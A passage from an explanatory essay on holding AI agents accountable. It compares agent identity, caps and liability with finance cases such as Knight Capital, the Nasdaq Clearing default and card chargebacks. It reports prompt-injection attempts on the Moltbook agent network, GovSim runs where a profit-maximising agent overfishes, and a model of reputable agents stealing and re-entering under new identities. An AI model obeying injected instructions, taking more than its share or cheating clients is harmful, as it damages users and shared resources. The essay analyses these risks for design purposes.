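One alternative is to attach the cap to something scarcer than a name. Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, limits how many of its relay servers can share one internet address. It raised this limit from two to four and then to eight in 2023, according to *Identity Amortization* (2026). Someone who wanted to run 80 relays needed 40 addresses when the limit was two and needs ten now that it is eight. Another option is to cap a route that all the identities must use. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposed system for authorising agents' payments, takes roughly this approach. In its tests, the amount that two simpler policies authorised grew in proportion to the number of fake identities, while AgentValve's total stayed the same.

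### Sharing a lake

Even if nobody can enforce a limit on the total, agents might choose to hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GovSim, a set of simulations in which five language-model agents share a resource. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

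The researchers tried fifteen models on fishing and two similar problems involving pasture and pollution. Most models exhausted the resource in every run, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 53% of runs. The researchers mainly blamed poor foresight, and groups lasted significantly longer when the instructions explained what would happen if everyone took too much.

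Foresight helped less when one agent ignored the others' interests. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33%, and the catch was divided much less equally. Sometimes the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing test in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, and the same models passed and failed as in the original test, although they ran each only three times. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3, which fished sustainably, with GPT-4o-mini, which overfished. Four DeepSeek agents could sustain the fish stock with one GPT-4o-mini agent among them. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, the stock collapsed in the first month. The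 overfishing agents were often willing to cut back after the others spoke to them, but by then there might be too few fish left.

These models are all old now. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs a minimum catch to survive. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. That share rose to 75% when agents could vote for binding laws such as catch limits, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could only just feed everyone, the share was 5% with or without laws. The laws were also easier to enforce than they would be on the open internet, because the simulation applied them automatically and no agent could ignore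 them.

Better models may fix the failures of foresight, but agents that show restraint would still have to accept a smaller catch. If one agent takes 30 tons a month whatever the others do, the other four can save the lake only by cutting their catch from 10 tons each to 5. Over a year, that agent would take 360 tons and each of the others 60. If the four keep taking 10 tons each, the group catches 70 tons in the first month, the lake recovers only to 60, and the next month's catch empties it.

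Commercial competition adds to the pressure. A travel agent program that checks fares once a minute, to spare the airline's website, will lose cheap seats to one that checks every second. This gives its customers a reason to switch and its developer a reason to drop the limit. Every developer might prefer that all the programs check once a minute, but none gains by being the only one to do so.

### Who can add up the total?

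Spending caps are different because they mostly protect the company that sets them. A working limit would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars, and its rivals could not have gained much by going without one. A deployer can adopt spending caps, tool permissions and approval steps on its own, even in an open ecosystem. Since Knight neglected its own interest, a government might still want to require these controls, as the Market Access Rule does for brokers. It would not need to track every agent in the world, because each company would be responsible for its own.

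Call-rate limits can protect a company from a runaway bill and a shared website from overload. A company can limit its own agents to control its bill, but the load on the website depends on everyone's agents together. The website can cap the total number of calls it accepts, but to share that total fairly it has to know which agents have the same owner.

Limiting how much one owner holds across several platforms requires an equivalent of the CFTC, whether the holdings are concert tickets, medical appointments or rented computing power. Every platform would have to report holdings in the same units and name the owner behind each account. Somebody would also have to decide who controls an agent, since the customer gives it a task but the model determines the steps. If the company that supplies the model counted as the controller, millions of unrelated customers would share a single limit, but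 if the customer did, agents running on the same model could all buy the same thing at once without breaking any limit.

Money is probably the easiest thing to add up, because it has a standard unit and banks already have to identify their customers. A bank could apply one spending limit to all the agents that pay from a customer's accounts, whatever names the agents use. But the bank would not see the customer's accounts at other banks, or anything the agents did for free.

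## Moltbook, early 2026: agents without registered owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had 1.5 million agents within days. Researchers traced them to only about 17,000 human owners. A financial regulator that bans a trader can use records that link accounts to people and companies. Moltbook had few such records, so an agent it banned could have returned almost immediately under a new name.

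### How agents joined

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, designed it for agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on its user's computer, where it can open files and send messages through apps such as Signal, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). Anyone can install it without asking permission, so nobody has a full list of its users.

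An owner signed an agent up to Moltbook by pointing it to a file of instructions. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the network, the agent could register with a single request, and the site didn't check who sent it. The owner claimed the account afterwards by confirming an e-mail address and posting on X. From then on, the agent fetched fresh instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed them, reading the feed and sometimes posting or commenting.

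This routine gave Moltbook's operator a central point of control, because every agent that followed it fetched the same file. *Form Without Function* proposes that agents do whatever the routine contains and neglect rules kept in separate documents. If that is right, the operator could have slowed much of the network by editing that file. But the edit would not have revealed who owned the agents or affected accounts that people ran with their own scripts.

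### What researchers measured

The ownership figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to the public because of a configuration error. They give an average of 88 agents per owner, but this is a poor guide to the typical owner because Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that one researcher showed a single agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts. The figure of 17,000 owners is also not a reliable count of people, because one person can claim agents through several e-mail addresses.

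The same error would have let an outsider post as any agent on the site. Moltbook fixed it within hours of Wiz's warning. Even without the error, nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one, as Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026).

Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first 72 hours. They found 506 prompt injection attempts, about one for every 45 items. A prompt injection is text written so that a model reading it treats it as an instruction, for example to vote for a post. We can't infer from the number of attempts how many agents obeyed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that agent networks are especially exposed because one agent's output becomes another's input.

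Riegler said that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators among the agents to behave that way, according to *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from his research institute, Simula. So there were people to hold responsible, but readers could see at most an owner's X handle, and anyone can open an X account under an invented name.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, when the site claimed about 2.8 million agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. By 1 October it reported 2.92 million but had verified and linked 214,000 of them (7.3%) to a human, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Exame also found that ten accounts had written 52% of a sample of posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the early weeks. Moltbook can now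 require a poster to pass a reverse captcha, a test meant to be easy for software and hard for people. The test may keep humans from posing as agents, but it does not identify an agent's owner.

### How finance identifies participants

A US brokerage firm must register with the SEC and join FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. Its traders and salespeople register too, and each receives a number that stays with them when they change firms. If FINRA bars someone, no member firm may employ them, and any firm that looks up their number will find the bar. The bar is effective because it applies to the person, whichever firm they approach next. But it covers only the securities industry, and some barred brokers have gone on to sell insurance.

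Brokers must identify ordinary investors, who don't register with a regulator themselves. Before opening an account, a US broker collects a customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number and verifies their identity. For a company, it must generally also identify anyone who owns 25% or more. Investigators can then trace a suspicious trade to a person, and the broker can turn away anyone on a sanctions list. A customer expelled by one broker can still apply to another, unless a court or regulator has banned them from trading.

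Organisations also have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code. Governments created the system after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008 and regulators struggled to work out which of its companies owed what to whom. Dozens of accredited organisations issue the codes under common rules. The records can name a company's parents, and regulators use them to add up one group's exposure across markets. The code does not keep anyone out, because the founder of a disgraced company can form a new one and get a new code.

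The consolidated audit trail, which the SEC ordered after the flash crash of 2010, records orders for US-listed shares and options from arrival to trade or cancellation. Each record includes a customer code, so regulators can follow one customer through several brokers. In February 2025 the SEC let brokers stop reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, since a breach could expose millions of people. The codes remained, so an investigator could still see that two accounts belonged to one person and ask the broker for the name. Regulators can use the audit trail to help find offenders, but they need other powers to ban them.

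Trading software comes under these checks through its owner. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a program can't become a counterparty in traditional finance until somebody opens an account for it, passes the customer checks and settles who is liable. On a public blockchain, software can trade from a wallet that nobody has had to link to a person.

### When reputation keeps an agent honest

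A market might manage without owners' names if agents had reputations worth protecting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, worked out when this is enough. In their model, clients entrust more business to an agent with good ratings and a long record. Each period the agent can serve them honestly for a fee, or steal part of what they have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. Leaving aside a deposit that the model also allows, the agent stays honest if

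f·v − c + β·K ≥ θ·v − κ + β·N

The left side is the value of honesty, and the right side is the value of cheating.

- v is the amount of business that clients entrust to the agent this period.
- f is the share of v that an honest agent earns as its fee.
- c is what the agent spends on doing the work well.
- β, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned next period.
- K is the value of the agent's future if it keeps its reputation.
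- θ is the share of v that the agent can steal.
- κ is the cost of re-entering the market after cheating.
- N is the value of the agent's future under the new identity.

The condition is easiest to work out when reputations change very slowly. The agent then gains almost nothing from extra quality, so c falls to zero, and honest work earns the same fee every period. The left side becomes f·v/(1 − β).

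Gatta and colleagues use illustrative values of 6% for f and 70% for θ. Suppose the most trusted agent handles $1,000 of business a month. On that scale, their re-entry cost is $50, and a new identity attracts $10 of business a month. With β at 0.9, the top agent's honest fees of $60 a month are worth $600 in total. If it cheats, it steals $700, pays $50 to re-enter and earns fees worth $5.40 under its new name. Cheating therefore nets $655.40, which is more than the $600 from honest work, so the agent cheats.

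An agent with $400 of business stays honest because its fees are worth $240 and cheating would bring $235.40. Cheating starts to pay at about $446 of business. Here, the agents with good reputations are the most likely to steal, even though people usually treat a good reputation as a reason to trust someone. This happens when an agent can steal more from its current business than that business would ever earn it in fees (θ > f/(1 − β)).

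A more patient agent, with β at 0.95, would stay honest at every size under the same $50 re-entry cost. If re-entry were free, such an agent with $200 of business would do better by cheating. It could expect $240 from honest work. Cheating would bring $140 at once, and the agent could then steal $7 a month from the clients of one new identity after another, which is worth another $133, for a total of $273. With the $50 cost, cheating would bring only $101.40.

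These calculations overstate how well reputation deters cheating, because they assume that a new identity never grows beyond $10 of business a month. An agent that could rebuild its reputation quickly would have more reason to cheat. It might rebuild it through a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent participants, by having its other accounts praise the new one. The model does not include such fake ratings.

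Gatta and colleagues also compared two punishments and found that making a cheat start again generally deters more than letting it continue with a worse rating, because the long record behind the old name still attracts clients. A platform can impose this punishment without knowing the owner, but how well it deters depends on how much clients distrust newcomers. As Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when anyone can return under a new name, honest newcomers also have to put up with poor treatment until they prove themselves.

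### Registration without a registrar

In the 2002 paper that introduced the term Sybil attack, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The schemes developers now propose for agents are still subject to this result. Some spread the vouching among many issuers, and others make extra identities harder to get.

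A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder controls with a secret cryptographic key, without a registrar. If Moltbook's agents had signed their posts with keys kept on their owners' computers, readers could have detected an intruder's forged posts, but a program could still have created a million identifiers almost as easily as one.

Verifiable credentials add an issuer. A bank, for example, could sign a statement that an identifier belongs to one of its customers, and a website could check the signature without contacting the bank. The website would still have to decide which issuers to trust, and the credentials would have to work across platforms. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) lists portable agent identity as an unresolved problem.

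Web Bot Auth, a set of draft internet standards, lets an agent sign its requests to websites. The website checks the signature against a key that the agent's operator publishes under its own domain name. This reliably distinguishes a known company's agent from an impostor. But if a million people use that company's agent, their requests may all carry the company's signature, so the website can't tell which customer is misbehaving. And an operator with a bad reputation can register a new domain for about $10 a year.

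ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides three public registries for agents' identities, clients' feedback and outside checks on agents' work. As Gatta and colleagues point out, it gives an agent a lasting identity on the blockchain without establishing who is economically responsible for the agent. Each identity is a token that its owner can normally transfer, so someone could buy an agent with a good record and then cheat its clients.

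Proof of personhood comes closest to limiting how many identities one person can have. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans a person's irises and issues a credential only if those irises are not already registered. Holders can prove they are unique people without giving their names. A website could then limit each credential to, say, three agents. But people can lend or sell their credentials, so a determined buyer could still collect many.

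The non-profit Let's Encrypt is an encouraging precedent for issuing credentials on a huge scale. Websites use certificates to prove to browsers that they control their domain names. Many owners once paid for certificates and installed them by hand. Since 2015 Let's Encrypt has issued them free and automatically, and hundreds of millions of websites now use its certificates. A similar service could give every agent a signing key at almost no cost.

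However, a website certificate shows only that a visitor has reached the domain in the address bar, and a fraudster's domain can have a valid certificate too. Let's Encrypt can automate the check because software can test control of a domain in seconds. It has no comparable test for whether two domains have the same owner, or whether that owner has cheated before. Control is also centralized, since a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, an established issuer that had repeatedly failed to meet the rules. Agent credentials would need someone with similar power over careless issuers.

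An employer can easily vouch for its own agents, and official work has concentrated on that case. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity and access standards to agents. Applying these standards could help a company know which of its agents opened a file and on whose authority. It would help less with a stranger's agent on a site like Moltbook, and NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies.

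### Taking a credential back

Revoking a credential works only if the people who rely on it find out. Browsers once commonly checked with the issuer whether a website's certificate was still valid, but the check revealed which site the user was visiting. If the issuer didn't respond, most browsers loaded the site anyway. The issuer Let's Encrypt shut down its service for these checks in 2025, largely because of the privacy problem, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates. It also offers certificates that last about six days, so that a bad one soon expires.

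Agents could use credentials that expire after an hour, but software can do serious damage in less time than that, as Knight Capital's faulty router did. Short-lived credentials also make every agent depend on its issuer to renew them. If an issuer's servers failed for an afternoon, the honest agents that rely on it would stop working.

If an issuer cancels only one agent's key, the owner can start another agent. Canceling the owner's credential may also stop a harmless agent that orders the owner's medicine, and the owner can still apply to another issuer. FINRA's bars work because all its member firms must respect them. Issuers of agent credentials would need a shared list of banned owners, and rules for who may add a name and how a person can appeal.

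### The case against compulsory identity

Identity checks create records that can leak. The database that Wiz found open contained private messages between agents and about 35,000 e-mail addresses. A central record of everything people's agents read, bought and asked would be far more sensitive, and a government could use it to find its critics.

Compulsory identity checks would also shut people out. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have good reasons to avoid an iris scan, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting iris data there.

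Friedman and Resnick proposed a solution to part of the privacy problem. A trusted intermediary would give each person one pseudonym per website, using cryptography that prevents even the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belongs to whom. A website could ban the pseudonym and keep the person from coming back without learning their name. But nobody could link a person's pseudonyms on different websites, so the ban would apply only to that website. A ban across all websites requires someone to be able to connect a person's accounts.

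The US audit trail offers a compromise, in which regulators see a lasting code for each customer and the broker keeps the customer's name. Websites could similarly see a code for an agent's owner, while the code's issuer kept the name and released it only under a court order. Sites could then enforce one another's bans on an owner, but they could also share information about owners who had done nothing wrong.

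Self-hosted agents are a harder problem because no issuer can force a credential on an OpenClaw agent that runs on its owner's computer. If the agent uses a commercial AI model, the model's provider may know who pays, but an owner with suitable hardware can run a freely downloadable model instead. A legal duty to register would mostly affect people willing to comply.

Websites could enforce the rule themselves, without finding the agent's computer, by letting any agent read public pages but requiring a credential to post, book or buy. But an agent can operate an ordinary web browser and pass for a human visitor. To prevent this, a website would have to ask people for credentials too, which would extend the privacy and exclusion problems to everyone who uses it. A website that did this alone would probably lose visitors to its competitors.

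For many purposes, a website may not need to know who owns an agent. It could limit unknown agents to small transactions, as clients do with newcomers in the reputation model, or ask their owners for a deposit. Clearinghouses require deposits even from members whose identities they have thoroughly checked, because a well-known firm can still fail to pay.

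## The Nasdaq Clearing default of September 2018: how a clearinghouse absorbs losses

In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts on his own account, could not pay what he owed to Nasdaq Clearing, a clearinghouse in Stockholm. His losses exceeded his collateral by €114 million. The traders on the other side of his bets still got their money, because the clearinghouse covered €7 million of the gap and took the other €107 million from a fund its members had paid into.

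### How clearing works

When two members of a clearinghouse agree on a trade, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones at the same price, one with each of them. If the price changes, the clearinghouse gains on one contract what it loses on the other, so it is at risk only if a member fails to pay.

The clearinghouse can also cancel debts against one another, which is called netting. Suppose A owes B €100, B owes C €80 and C owes A €70. If they settle separately, €250 changes hands, and if A fails, B is €100 short and may be unable to pay C. If all three debts run through a clearinghouse, each party settles only the difference between what it owes and what it is owed, so A pays €30, B receives €20 and C receives €10. If A fails before paying, the clearinghouse has to cover only €30.

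Futures contracts can run for years, so the clearinghouse also has to guard against debts that may arise later. Suppose A agrees to buy 10,000 megawatt-hours of next year's electricity at €40 each. A posts €4 per megawatt-hour, or €40,000, as initial margin, which is collateral against a sudden loss. The next day the price falls to €39. A's contract has lost €10,000, so A pays that amount to the clearinghouse, which passes it to the seller. These daily payments stop losses from building up.

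Then the price drops to €32 in one day. A owes €70,000 and can't pay. The clearinghouse pays the seller and auctions A's contract to other members, but the contract is large and the best bidder wants €10,000 to take it over. The total loss is €80,000, and the clearinghouse covers it in a fixed order:

- A's margin pays the first €40,000.
- A's own contribution to the default fund pays €5,000.
- The clearinghouse's capital pays €5,000.
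- The other members' contributions to the fund pay the last €30,000, in proportion to their size.

A member that had put in a tenth of the others' money would lose €3,000, even though it had never traded with A.

### One trader's bet

Aas had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together, according to the Bank for International Settlements article *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). (A CCP, or central counterparty, is a clearinghouse.) Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed the prices apart instead. On 10 September the gap widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour. The largest one-day change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the clearinghouse had set its margin to cover about €4, according to Nasdaq's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The clearinghouse demanded more collateral that day, Aas paid only part of it, and at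 8:20 the next morning the clearinghouse declared him in default.

Little in Aas's record suggested trouble. He had traded power for more than a decade and was Norway's biggest taxpayer in 2016, according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), by the futures industry association FIA. He had met every margin call in the week before the default, and the Norwegian regulator confirmed that he had not breached its position limits.

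Nasdaq gave Aas a 50% margin discount for holding both Nordic and German contracts because their prices usually moved together. If each side had needed €100 of margin on its own, he would have posted €100 in total instead of €200. The discount made sense only while the prices moved together, and Aas lost money when they moved apart. He also posted no extra margin for the size of his position, although it made up a large share of a shrinking market and would be expensive to sell quickly. BIS found the reasons for this unclear, but mentioned a suggestion that clearinghouses sometimes keep margins low to compete for business.

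Nasdaq invited only four of its members to bid for the position. The loss then ran through the clearinghouse's resources in this order:

| Source of money | Amount used |
|---|---|
| Aas's collateral and fund contribution | All of it |
| Nasdaq Clearing's first layer of capital | €7 million, all of it |
| Other commodity members' default fund | €107 million of €166 million |
| Nasdaq Clearing's second layer of capital | None |
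| Default fund shared by all its markets | None |
| Further sums that members had guaranteed | None |

Aas's portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the margin that commodity members had posted, but its failure used up nearly two-thirds of their default fund. All the members refilled the fund within days, as required. Statkraft, a Norwegian power company, put in €5 million (*EUR 5m to default fund*, 2018).

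The members recovered some of this money. Aas agreed to sell his assets to repay them (Nasdaq, *Update on Commodities Member Default*, 2018). A year later, the sales had raised more than 160 million kroner ($18 million), according to Bloomberg's *Star Trader's Default Still Rattling Power Market a Year Later*. Nasdaq Clearing also paid its members about €20 million and put their final losses at 250–350 million Swedish kronor (roughly €25–35 million).

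A much bigger failure had gone better in 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed and a London clearinghouse had to unwind 66,390 of the bank's interest-rate trades, with a face value of $9 trillion. This used about a third of Lehman's margin and cost the other members nothing. Lehman's positions were fairly balanced and were in a huge market, so the clearinghouse could reduce the risk first and hold auctions over several weeks.

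Members of Nasdaq Clearing had reason to complain, since they paid 94% of the gap and had not set Aas's margin. Chris Perkins of Citigroup argued at an industry conference that a defaulter's own collateral should cover nearly all losses, with help from other members only in extreme cases. A manager from a rival clearinghouse said her firm would have charged Aas enough extra margin to cover the whole loss. Putting more of the clearinghouse's own money at risk before its members' money can also encourage caution. After the default, Nasdaq added 200 million kronor (about €19 million) to its first layer for 90 days, then in December extended this until further notice (Nasdaq, 2018). But Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing warned that requiring clearinghouses to put up 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits.

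### What the regulator found

In January 2021, Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, formally warned Nasdaq Clearing and fined it 300 million kronor (about €30 million). Its decision, *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), found serious faults in how the clearinghouse vetted its members. Every member in a given category needed the same minimum capital, however large its positions. Nasdaq Clearing checked members' capital once a year, using annual reports that could be out of date. Aas was the only private individual among its members, and its rules did not clearly allow individuals to join.

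The regulator also objected to how Nasdaq handled the positions after the default. Nasdaq had auctioned contracts that roughly mirrored Aas's, so that gains on one set would offset losses on the other, and it kept both sets until June 2019. Yet in a statement the week of the default, Nasdaq (2018) said it had closed all of the positions within 48 hours. A clearinghouse may use such contracts to contain a default, but only for as long as it needs them.

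A separate fault became known in November 2018. Since 2015, Nasdaq Clearing's software had been netting some contracts in kronor against others in euros without converting the currency. On the day it reported the error, Nasdaq Clearing had collected about €50 million too little in margin. After some foreign news reports confused this error with the default, Finansinspektionen (2021) stated that it had not established any causal link between the two.

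Nasdaq Clearing appealed. It argued, among other things, that the regulator's regular reviews had accepted its membership rules. Finansinspektionen replied that those reviews reached no final verdict. In November 2022 an appeal court, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), upheld the warning but cut the fine to 250 million kronor. The court accepted evidence that the mirror contracts carried no market risk after October 2018 if Nasdaq held both sets together, but agreed that Nasdaq had kept them too long.

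### When the clearinghouse fails

After the 2008 financial crisis, European law required traders to clear many contracts they had previously settled between themselves. According to Finansinspektionen, this replaced many exposures between individual firms with large exposures to a few clearinghouses. Critics object that this concentrates risk, because a clearinghouse can protect its other members when one trading firm fails, but its own failure would harm all of them at once.

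Such failures are rare. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts only three in the previous 50 years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. Each happened after prices swung unusually wildly and members failed to meet margin calls. The Hong Kong clearinghouse closed for four days until the government rescued it with HK$1 billion. Smaller shocks can also cause losses for other members in calm markets. In 2013 a trading error at a small South Korean broker cost the surviving members of its clearinghouse more than $40 million.

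Clearinghouses also ask for more margin when prices move fast, which can add to forced selling. A member that could pay within a week can still default if the payment is due today, and the system may then need emergency lending from outside.

### What clearing would need from agents

A clearinghouse can transfer a failed member's position to someone else because the contracts are standard. If an AI agent fails halfway through redesigning a company's website, the company can hire another agent, but an auction could not price the unfinished job overnight. Agents also buy more standard things, such as computing time and access to data. If the companies behind the agents traded these on credit, a clearinghouse could net the debts between them.

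A clearinghouse for AI agents would also need frequent prices. When Aas's bet lost value, Nasdaq knew the same day and could demand more collateral. If an agent spends a month entering wrong figures in a company's accounts, there is no daily price to warn anyone of the problem.

Nasdaq Clearing's experience shows how hard it is to vet members, even when a clearinghouse has fewer than 200 of them and knows their names. An operator that can't link agents to their owners would not know whose finances to check. It could demand full payment or a large deposit from everyone, but this would remove much of the advantage of trading on credit.

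Finally, a clearinghouse needs members that are unlikely to fail together. Major clearinghouses must now hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members at once. One faulty update could cause hundreds of agents that share an AI model to fail, which might exhaust a fund sized for two defaults. Nasdaq Clearing relied too heavily on two prices moving together, while the designers of a fund for agents could wrongly assume that failures are independent.

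Clearing also protects against a different risk from the ones that people who use agents are likely to worry about. A clearinghouse makes sure that a trader gets paid. Someone who sends an agent shopping has usually paid already, and wants to know what happens if the goods don't arrive or the agent buys the wrong ones.

### Who pays for an agent's purchase

Card networks already handle many of these cases. Suppose an agent pays $300 by card for headphones that never arrive. The user complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank refunds the money and reclaims it from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. This is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with proof of delivery, and if the banks can't agree, the card network decides. If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank bears the loss, so banks vet merchants before accepting them and sometimes hold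 back part of their takings. Card networks share some features with clearinghouses, including vetted members and an agreed order in which parties bear losses.

Mastercard Agent Pay and its competitor, Visa Intelligent Commerce, give an agent a payment token that stands in for the user's card number and can limit what the agent spends. The payment travels over the ordinary card network, so a dispute starts from the ordinary card rules. If a thief takes over the token, US law limits a credit card holder's liability to $50, and the networks generally waive even that. The user's bank or the merchant bears the loss, depending largely on whether the bank had authenticated the purchase.

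The card rules are least helpful when an agent has permission to buy but chooses badly. Suppose a user asks for a hotel room with free cancellation, and the agent books one without it. The hotel has supplied what the agent ordered, so it has a good defence against a chargeback. The user allowed the agent to pay, so the purchase probably doesn't count as unauthorised. The user may therefore have to bear the loss unless the bank or the agent's developer volunteers to cover it. The developer is not normally a party to a chargeback, even if its software misread the request. A record of the user's instructions would help show who made the mistake, but making the developer pay would still require a new rule.

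A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. With x402, a protocol from the crypto company Coinbase, an agent requests a page or a piece of data, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins and repeats the request, and the seller delivers once it has confirmed the payment. No bank can reverse the transfer, so a buyer who receives the wrong data, or nothing, can get a refund only if the seller sends one.

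This trade-off is reasonable for very small purchases. If a weather forecast costs a tenth of a cent, no one would spend time disputing it, and the fixed fee on a card payment, often around 30 cents, would be 300 times the price. An agent that receives a bad forecast can stop buying from that seller. The lack of a chargeback matters much more for a $900 laptop. A hijacked agent could also make thousands of tiny payments that add up to a large sum, so the user still needs a spending cap.

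Gong argues that once agents can make payments, market participants need to know who authorised an action, what limits applied and whether the seller delivered. This information may be scattered, because an agent can depend on one company's model, another's data and a third's wallet, and may pass part of the job to another agent. Chargebacks work partly because the banks already know which merchant received the money. If a chain of agents gives a buyer a bad result, any of several companies could be responsible.

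### Escrow and bonds

Without a card network, a buyer can use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. The escrow service doesn't need information about the seller's finances, so the seller can be an anonymous agent. But escrow protects only the payment. If a buyer pays an agent $20 to tidy a customer database and the agent deletes it, the buyer gets back the $20 but no compensation for the lost data.

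A forfeitable bond can cover more than the price of the job. The agent's owner deposits money in advance and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain:

p·B > G

Here p is the chance that a cheat is caught and loses the bond, B is the size of the bond, and G is what the agent could gain by cheating. If an agent could steal $700 and has a 50% chance of being caught, the bond must be more than $1,400. If only one theft in ten is caught, the bond must be more than $7,000.

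Larger bonds also cost honest owners more, because they tie up more money and owners lose more when a judge wrongly finds fault. If a judge wrongly finds fault with 2% of honest jobs, a $1,400 bond costs an honest owner $28 per job on average, and a $7,000 bond costs $140. Few people would accept either cost for a job that pays $20. A bond can therefore deter cheating cheaply only if someone can tell good work from bad reliably and at low cost.

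Software can detect some breaches, such as a file that arrived after a deadline or an agent that made more requests than it was allowed, and a program on a blockchain could then release or seize the deposit automatically. It can't easily determine whether legal research was careless or whether the customer was to blame for a vague instruction. Another AI model could assess these cases, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, and the losing side would want to appeal. A human arbitrator who charges $200 makes little sense for a $20 job. Platforms might reserve human judgment for large claims and accept less accurate decisions on small ones.

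The size of the bond should also depend on what the agent can do. Nasdaq Clearing's minimum capital requirement did not depend on how much a member stood to lose, and a flat $500 bond for every agent would have the same weakness. It would be excessive for an agent that books restaurants and trivial for one that can move $50,000. But an agent may become able to do more harm in the middle of a job, for example when somebody gives it a new password. The platform would have to notice and ask for a larger deposit before the agent used the password. Platforms that compete for customers would also be tempted to ask for smaller deposits.

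Money repairs some harms better than others. A bond can fully repay a customer who was overcharged by $80. If an agent publishes the medical records of 20,000 patients, a $10,000 bond comes to 50 cents per patient, and even a much larger sum would not make the records private again. If an agent lets an intruder into a company's network, money can pay for experts to search the computers, but they may never be sure they have found every hidden way back in. Finance hasn't solved this problem either. A clearinghouse can use its default fund when members fail to pay, but not for losses from its own IT failures or cyberattacks, as WatersTechnology's *Safe as Houses* points out. For harms like these, restricting an agent's access in advance helps more than requiring a deposit.

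### Insuring agents

A bond ties up the whole sum at risk, whereas insurance spreads losses across many owners. If one agent in 1,000 causes a loss of $200,000 each year, the average annual loss is $200 per agent, and an insurer can charge that plus its costs and profit.

Nobody knows whether the figure is one in 1,000. Suppose an insurer watches 500 agents for a year and sees no serious losses. The highest plausible rate is then about 0.6%, using a common statistical rule that divides 3 by the number observed. The average loss could be anywhere from close to zero to $1,200 per agent. More data would narrow the range, but companies rarely publicise their agents' failures, and a new version of the underlying model might make last year's data a poor guide.

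Insurers can begin without good data by capping each payout, making the owner pay the first part of any loss, and refusing cover to owners who don't use spending caps or approval steps. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. That comparison gives both sides a measurable test of whether a claim is valid. The same year, some US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

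Insurance also works best when losses are independent. One house fire doesn't usually cause 10,000 others, so the premiums on the other houses can pay for it. A flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in a week, as a hurricane does, and a single insurer might not have enough money to pay them. Insurers can pass part of such a risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but reinsurers have limits too. After the attacks of September 2001, reinsurers largely stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and insurers began to exclude it from their policies. Cover became widely available again after Congress agreed in 2002 that the government would share the largest losses.

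## The Panic of 1907: lending of last resort

Default funds and insurance pay for losses, but a bank can get into trouble without losing anything if too many customers want their cash on the same day. A lender of last resort lends to such a bank until the demand for cash subsides. In October 1907 the United States had no central bank to do this. A private association of New York banks lent to its own members, and the worst of the panic struck firms outside it.

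### Short of cash, or insolvent

Suppose two banks each owe their depositors $90 million.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $5 million | $5 million |
| Loans, at the value borrowers will eventually repay | $95 million | $80 million |
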